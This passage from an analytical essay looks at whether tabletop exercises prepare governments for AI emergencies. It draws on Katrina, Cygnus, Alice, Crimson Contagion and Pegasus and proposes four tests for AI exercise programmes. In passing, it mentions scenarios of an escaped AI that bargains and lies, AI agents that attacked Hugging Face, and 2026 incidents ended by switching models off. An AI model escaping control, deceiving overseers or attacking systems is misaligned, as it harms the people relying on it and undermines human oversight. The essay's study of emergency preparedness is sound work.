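Runs of the same model differ mainly because the software picks its words partly at random, whereas cabinets differ in their members and political circumstances. One cabinet might include a former general, another might have just lost an election, and a third might have a minister who distrusts the intelligence services. Running a model again is closer to asking one official the same question twice than to asking two officials. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, all five runs of a prompt agreed only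 43% of the time, but this is evidence of inconsistency rather than of differing experience.

Statisticians count n repeated answers from one player as only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent answers, where ρ is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between players rather than between repeated answers from the same player. If ρ is 0.2, 500 runs of one model count as about five independent players, and more runs cannot raise that above five. Eight models with 500 runs each would count as about 40.

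Even those 40 would be a sample of language models rather than of officials. They might not be independent, since companies train their models on much of the same text. Jensen and colleagues handle part of the problem by treating each scenario, not each answer, as the unit of analysis. Better models may not help. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) cites research in which models became more deterministic as they became more capable. If that pattern holds, further runs would add even less.

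### What organisers can use models for

Language models are already useful for writing tabletop exercises. Snow Globe can turn a short prompt into a scenario, list the people who would be involved and draft injects. Hays and White had ChatGPT run an exercise about a phishing attack on a university, pausing for decisions and playing the press office and human resources. They suggest "micro-tabletops", which one engineer could do every week on the system they maintain.

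Both papers demonstrate these uses, but neither measures whether the injects were as good as a professional's. That matters less than it would for a forecast, because a designer can read the injects and delete the bad ones. A model won't remove all of the three months' preparation, though, because much of it is spent agreeing objectives and finding a time when everyone can attend.

Organisers can also test a script on models before they use it on people. In the housing-benefit exercise described earlier, the third inject begins with the AI agent switched off, which would contradict the decision of any group that had voted to restore the agent's access to payments. If one group in ten voted that way, and model players did so equally often, 30 runs would have a 96% chance of exposing the problem. Models might be more obedient than people and never vote that way, so runs that reveal no flaw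 are only weak evidence that the script is sound, but any flaw they do reveal is real. Hogan and Brennen's program can run on a gaming laptop, so a government can test a secret scenario without sending it to an AI company.

A model could also play the escaped AI in Robot Insurgency, much as Red Kraken played Beijing for CSIS. The cabinet would then face an opponent that bargains and lies. But a model told to play a rogue AI may imitate the ones in films rather than behave like the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

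The evidence doesn't support using models to predict what a cabinet would do in an AI emergency. There seems to be no published study in which models and serving officials played through the same emergency. Testing models on famous crises wouldn't settle the question, because their training data probably includes how those crises ended. Researchers in this field are mostly careful about this. Hogan and Brennen warn against trusting the raw probabilities from their runs, and *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) states that it does not aim to show that models mirror human decision-makers or states. Payne thinks simulation could become a powerful tool if researchers first calibrate it against human reasoning. For AI emergencies, that would require many games with human players, and the shortage of such games is the main reason for using models.

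## Do exercises improve the response when the emergency comes?

An exercise that doesn't predict anyone's decisions can still be useful if it reveals a weakness while there is time to fix it. Exercises held before Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and Covid-19 in 2020 revealed weaknesses that later caused much of the damage, but governments fixed few of them in time.

### Hurricane Pam and Katrina

In August 2000, after a storm had narrowly missed New Orleans, Louisiana asked FEMA to pay for a plan for a catastrophic hurricane. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's report on Katrina, describes the delays that followed. FEMA finally approved the money in March 2004, and the state had until the end of September to spend it. Planners usually write a plan and then test it, but there wasn't time, so they used an exercise to write it. Most AI exercises also start without a plan to test.

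For a week in July 2004, more than 300 federal, state and local officials and volunteers worked through a fictional storm called Hurricane Pam, which flooded New Orleans and killed more than 60,000 people. FEMA had thought the first proposal too expensive, so the state removed six topics, including evacuation before the storm, which other studies had covered. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006), the record of a hearing on the exercise, notes that the scenario also left out levee breaks, which happened in Katrina. Water flowed over the levees that protect the city but did not break them in the exercise.

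The contractor produced a 120-page draft plan within two weeks, and then the work slowed. FEMA postponed a follow-up session in September because it couldn't find $15,000 for travel, about 1% of what it eventually committed to the project. In *Hurricane Katrina*, the Senate found that Louisiana should have thought harder about filling such gaps itself.

A workshop on transport finally met in late July 2005. Its members thought they had done less than 10% of the planning for buses. They wanted 600 buses in place 50 hours before a storm, while a FEMA official suggested using 5,000 buses to move 75,000 people a day, only 15 per bus. Nobody had yet worked out which figure was sensible. New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. The contractor delivered a draft transport plan on 27 August, two days before Katrina arrived.

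| Task | Planning before Katrina | What happened in Katrina |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue by boat and helicopter | Draft plan from July 2004 | Crews took thousands of people to dry ground |
| Medical checks for rescued people | Draft plan, refined a few days before the storm | Staff used two of the three planned sites |
| Supplying food and water | Planners considered it complete | The National Guard used lessons from Pam, but many rescued people had neither |
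| Buses for rescued people | Less than 10% complete | Many people waited for days |
| Moving patients out of flooded hospitals | Players foresaw the problem but didn't solve it | Responders had no finished plan |

The tasks with more complete plans generally went better. This is fairly good evidence that the exercise helped, because all of these tasks were carried out in the same storm and by many of the same agencies. But the planners may have finished the plans for the easy tasks first, and those tasks would probably have gone better anyway. Finding thousands of buses and drivers, for example, is harder than choosing a site for a medical tent.

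People involved in Pam also credited it with saving lives. Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) reports that state and local officials argued that ideas from the exercise had reduced the damage. Madhu Beriwal, who ran the contractor, agreed. They all had reasons to defend the project. Katrina did kill far fewer people than the fictional storm, but it passed about 15 miles east of New Orleans, so not much of the difference can be credited to the exercise.

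### Exercise Cygnus and Covid-19 in Britain

Exercise Cygnus took place over three days in October 2016. More than 950 people rehearsed the response to an influenza pandemic in its seventh week, with up to half the population infected and 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. Ministers and officials held four simulated meetings of COBR. The exercise report concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It also listed 22 detailed lessons, including the need for more support from social care if hospitals moved patients there to free beds.

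According to *Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (Hallett, 2024), a ministerial committee discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017 without mentioning the exercise's main conclusion. The committee did agree that the government should consider encouraging non-essential workers to stay at home, plan for several kinds of pandemic, and examine more radical ways to control transmission.

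In March the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, but its work plan left out all three of these points. By August, the head of the government's emergency planning secretariat was warning that the programme lacked resources. The work was originally due to finish by early 2018, but that April two ministers told colleagues there was more to do and promised another update in early 2019. The board didn't meet between November 2018 and November 2019. Its next meeting after that was on 23 January 2020, when Covid-19 was already spreading.

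Some of the work proved useful, because the board's plan included a draft pandemic bill that officials could adapt when they wrote the Coronavirus Act in March 2020. An unused bill can keep most of its value for two years, unlike a pool of trained staff.

A smaller exercise would have been more useful if the government had fully acted on it. In February 2016, Exercise Alice simulated an outbreak of MERS, a deadly disease caused by a coronavirus, that grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts. The players discussed South Korea's outbreak of the year before, when the authorities quarantined about 17,000 people. The exercise report listed 12 actions, including a briefing on the South Korean experience and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The Department of Health never assigned the actions to anyone. It partly completed some of them, but not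 the briefing or the comparison.

South Korea prepared much better, with more isolation beds and laboratories that could expand testing quickly. But it was responding to a real outbreak, which probably freed up more money than any exercise could have. Real emergencies can also mislead officials. Hallett concludes that the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009 gave British governments a false sense of security, and the Cygnus players relied on their memories of it instead of reading the plans. Officials who remember the AI incidents of 2026, which a cooperative company ended by switching off its own models, could make the same mistake.

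### Crimson Contagion and Covid-19 in the United States

In 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rehearsed an influenza pandemic in a four-stage series called Crimson Contagion. The stages were an internal tabletop exercise in January, a regional one in April, a federal seminar in May and a four-day functional exercise in August (City of Chicago, 2019). In the scenario, a flu began in China, spread with international tourists and was expected to make 110 million Americans ill, according to HuffPost, citing the New York Times.

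HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) is dated October. The final version, *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), is dated January, the month the United States confirmed its first case of Covid-19. The final report's key findings begin with legal authorities, funding and planning. Knowledge (XXG), a weak source because it is a copy of Wikipedia, summarises the findings as too little money for a severe pandemic, confusion about which federal agency did what, and trouble getting accurate information to hospitals.

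HuffPost reports that the administration did little about many of the lessons from the August exercise. The five months between the exercise and the first case were too short to build factories for masks or vaccines, but the administration could have settled who was in charge. HHS led the federal response until March 2020, when the White House gave the lead to FEMA.

The exercise may have helped the people who took part. Government Technology reports that dozens of staff from Connecticut's health department participated, and that many of them later led the state's response to Covid-19. Researchers would learn little from comparing the 15 states whose officials took part with the others, because states that join exercises may already be better prepared, and the virus reached some states weeks before others. Connecticut, for example, is next to New York, which had one of the worst early outbreaks.

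### Exercise Pegasus

Britain held Exercise Pegasus, its largest pandemic exercise, in autumn 2025. It is a good test of whether the government learned from the earlier exercises Cygnus and Alice. Pegasus took place on three days over six weeks, according to UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) and ministerial statements republished by Parallel Parliament (2025).

| | Cygnus, 2016 | Pegasus, 2025 |
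|---|---|---|
| Disease | Influenza | A new enterovirus from a fictional island |
| Starting point | Week seven | The emergence of the disease, then containment and mitigation |
| Participants | More than 950 people, and 8 of 42 local resilience forums | Thousands of people from every department, nation and region |
| Findings | Local government's national body got the report through another organisation's lawsuit in 2020 | Early findings informed a public strategy, and the government promised a full report |

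The design of Pegasus addresses several of Hallett's criticisms. The players had to try to stop a disease other than influenza from spreading, whereas those in Cygnus joined when the disease was already everywhere. The organisers also ran a preparatory tabletop, Exercise Solaris. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reports that 17 local resilience forums complained in it of inconsistent guidance and limited resources. The organisers planned to use this feedback in designing Pegasus.

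It is harder to tell whether the government has acted on the findings. HefmA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy* describes a strategy, informed by Pegasus and backed by about £1 billion, that replaces the 2011 influenza strategy. National Health Executive lists the strategy's actions, which include drafting a law for all kinds of pandemic and improving mass testing and contact tracing. Hallett found that Britain lacked both mass testing and mass tracing before Covid-19. These are the right commitments, but the Flu Readiness Board also had a sensible list, so making them doesn't show that the government will carry them out.

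The Inquiry recommended that governments publish their findings within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. The last live day of Pegasus was 30 October 2025, so the deadlines would have been the end of January and April 2026. In January, a government whip told the House of Lords that the full report would come "this winter", after a recovery phase planned for the summer, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). There seems to be no published report as of late November 2026.

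A deadline that moves whenever the organisers add another phase won't put much pressure on anyone, though the government could fairly reply that the exercise isn't over until the recovery phase ends and that it has already used the early findings.

The Inquiry also recommended a UK-wide exercise at least every three years (reproduced in Scottish Government, 2026). On that schedule, the next one is due by autumn 2028. If a fix made after Pegasus doesn't work, the government might not find out until then unless it tests the fix separately.

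### What researchers measure

Most research on health and disaster exercises measures what participants think and know. A typical study gives staff a questionnaire before and after an exercise and reports that they feel more confident or answer more questions correctly afterward. In their review *What Is the Value of Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises?*, Skryabina and colleagues (2017) found much more evidence of this kind than about performance in real emergencies. Vykopal and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the literature on tabletop exercises.

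Researchers have good reasons to measure confidence. Real emergencies are rare and differ from one another, and nobody can randomly assign hospitals to face one. A questionnaire also costs almost nothing.

But confidence is a poor measure of performance. Suppose officials' average rating of their own readiness rises from four out of ten before an AI exercise to seven afterwards. They still won't be able to reach the cloud company if the emergency number in their plan belongs to someone who has retired. Confidence also depends on the size of the emergency people have in mind. In an English exercise in 2015, specialist hospital centres were confident that they could treat one Ebola patient, but serious problems came up when they considered several at once.

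It is worth measuring whether officials learn things that will save time in a crisis, such as which law lets them close a data centre. But knowledge fades and staff leave, so a test on the afternoon of the exercise will produce the highest scores. Giving the same questionnaire a year later to whoever then holds the job would be more informative.

The three disasters probably make exercises look more neglected than they are on average, though they still show that an accurate warning isn't enough. Investigators looked for earlier warnings because so many people had died, and an exercise report with 22 lessons is likely to contain something that looks prophetic. If a council fixed its pumps after a rehearsal and a flood then did little damage, there would be no public inquiry.

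### "Fantasy documents" and forgotten lessons

The sociologist Lee Clarke offers a harsher explanation in *Mission Improbable* (1999). He studied plans for disasters that nobody knew how to control, such as huge oil spills and nuclear war, and called them "fantasy documents". In his view, organisations use them to persuade the public, and sometimes themselves, that they can handle something they have never handled. An exercise could serve the same purpose, since a company that announces it has rehearsed its response to one of its models escaping sounds responsible even if the rehearsal went badly.

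Cygnus fits this theory only partly, because its report said plainly that the country couldn't cope, and the reassurance came from the follow-up instead. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that he had found it "reassuring" to hear about the Flu Readiness Board, because a structure with resources seemed to have everything under control. In November 2018 the board stopped meeting for a year. An official who hears that a working group is dealing with a finding should therefore ask what the group has finished and when it last met.

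Hallett's main criticism is that governments concentrated on holding exercises and writing reports, which became "an end in themselves". The rehearsals did their job and the failure was the governments', but exercises help little if that failure is common. For example, if an exercise has an 80% chance of revealing a serious weakness, the government repairs 20% of the weaknesses it learns about, and a repair prevents half the damage, the exercise prevents 8% of the expected damage. An exercise that always revealed the weakness would prevent 10%, while repairing 60% of the weaknesses found by the original exercise would prevent 24%. Organisers who have already found a serious gap should probably spend their next month repairing it instead of writing a better scenario.

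Critics also say exercises prepare people for the wrong threat. British planners concentrated on influenza, and no exercise in the four nations tested a pandemic-scale outbreak of a new infectious disease. Hallett notes that nobody at the health department looked at Alice and Cygnus together and asked how Britain might slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

No exercise can match the next emergency exactly, but some preparations work for many threats. More testing laboratories would have helped against influenza, MERS or Covid-19, and a current list of cloud companies' emergency contacts would help against a criminal or a rogue AI agent. Organisers can also use the last half hour of an exercise to change the cause of the emergency and ask which parts of the response would fail. This would be much cheaper than running a second exercise.

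Hallett considered the drawbacks of regular exercises, including the time they take from ministers who have more urgent work, and still recommended them. That seems right for pandemics, since Britain's exercises exposed weaknesses. The case for AI exercises relies more on analogy, because no government has yet faced an AI emergency of the kind it rehearsed.

### Four tests for an AI exercise programme

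These failures suggest four tests that outsiders could apply to any programme of AI exercises.

- **Each finding has a named owner and a deadline.** The owner should be a person or a single office with the money and authority to make the repair. Nobody owned the 12 actions from Exercise Alice.
- **The organisers repeat the exercise after the repair.** They should use the same problem with at least some new players, because the old ones may simply remember the answer.
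- **Some tests come without warning.** The government announced the dates of Pegasus beforehand, as Parallel Parliament (2025) shows, which is unavoidable when thousands of people take part. But one official can ring an emergency number at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. A few senior managers should know about the test, so that nobody shuts down a real service.
- **The organisers publish a report.** It should list the findings and, later, which of them remain open.

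Publication is the most controversial of these, because a report naming data centres that nobody can shut down would help an attacker. The organisers could withhold the details until they have made the repair, and publish only the number of findings, who is responsible for them and when each was closed. But secrecy can also hinder preparation. The Local Government Association, which represents English councils, first heard of Exercise Alice in autumn 2022. Its chief executive told the Inquiry that knowing about issues such as quarantine "would have changed what we were doing in our local planning".

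The table applies the tests to the AI exercises with the best public records.

| Exercise | Owners and deadlines | Repeated after a repair | Unannounced | Published report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, 2024 | None public | Partly: the second exercise tried out a draft playbook | None known | The scenario and the playbook, but no list of findings |
| RAND's American games | Recommendations without owners | Repeated, but not after a repair | None known | Yes, for several scenarios |
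| Germany, the Netherlands and France | None public | None known | None known | Yes |
| CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office | None public | None known | None known | Yes, with preliminary findings |
| CSIS and members of Congress | Recommendations without deadlines | None known | None known | A short article |
| OpenAI's internal exercises | None public | None known | None known | No |

No programme passes all four on the public evidence. Some may do better in private, since an agency can assign a repair without announcing it. But the Flu Readiness Board also worked in private, and the public did not learn until after the pandemic arrived that it had stopped meeting.

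CISA comes closest to meeting the second test, but it doesn't seem to have run an exercise on the finished playbook. Nobody outside the agency therefore knows whether companies would follow it under pressure.

RAND easily passes the last test, but it can't pass the first alone because a think tank has no authority to set deadlines for government departments. An agency that sends officials to a RAND game could agree beforehand to answer each recommendation in writing within three months, either accepting it with a date or rejecting it with a reason. Written rejections would be useful too. Some of the players' requests are probably bad ideas, and nobody outside government can tell whether officials have rejected or forgotten them.

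OpenAI's new fix, a 30-minute rule for severe alerts, is precise enough to test without warning, and the result would be a number of minutes.

Australia's government has accepted 18 recommendations after a real breach. It could apply the same tests to them, starting with who is responsible for mandatory reporting and by what date. Britain hasn't publicly scheduled its first exercise on AI agents, so it can decide who will be responsible for the findings before anyone knows how much it will cost to act on them.
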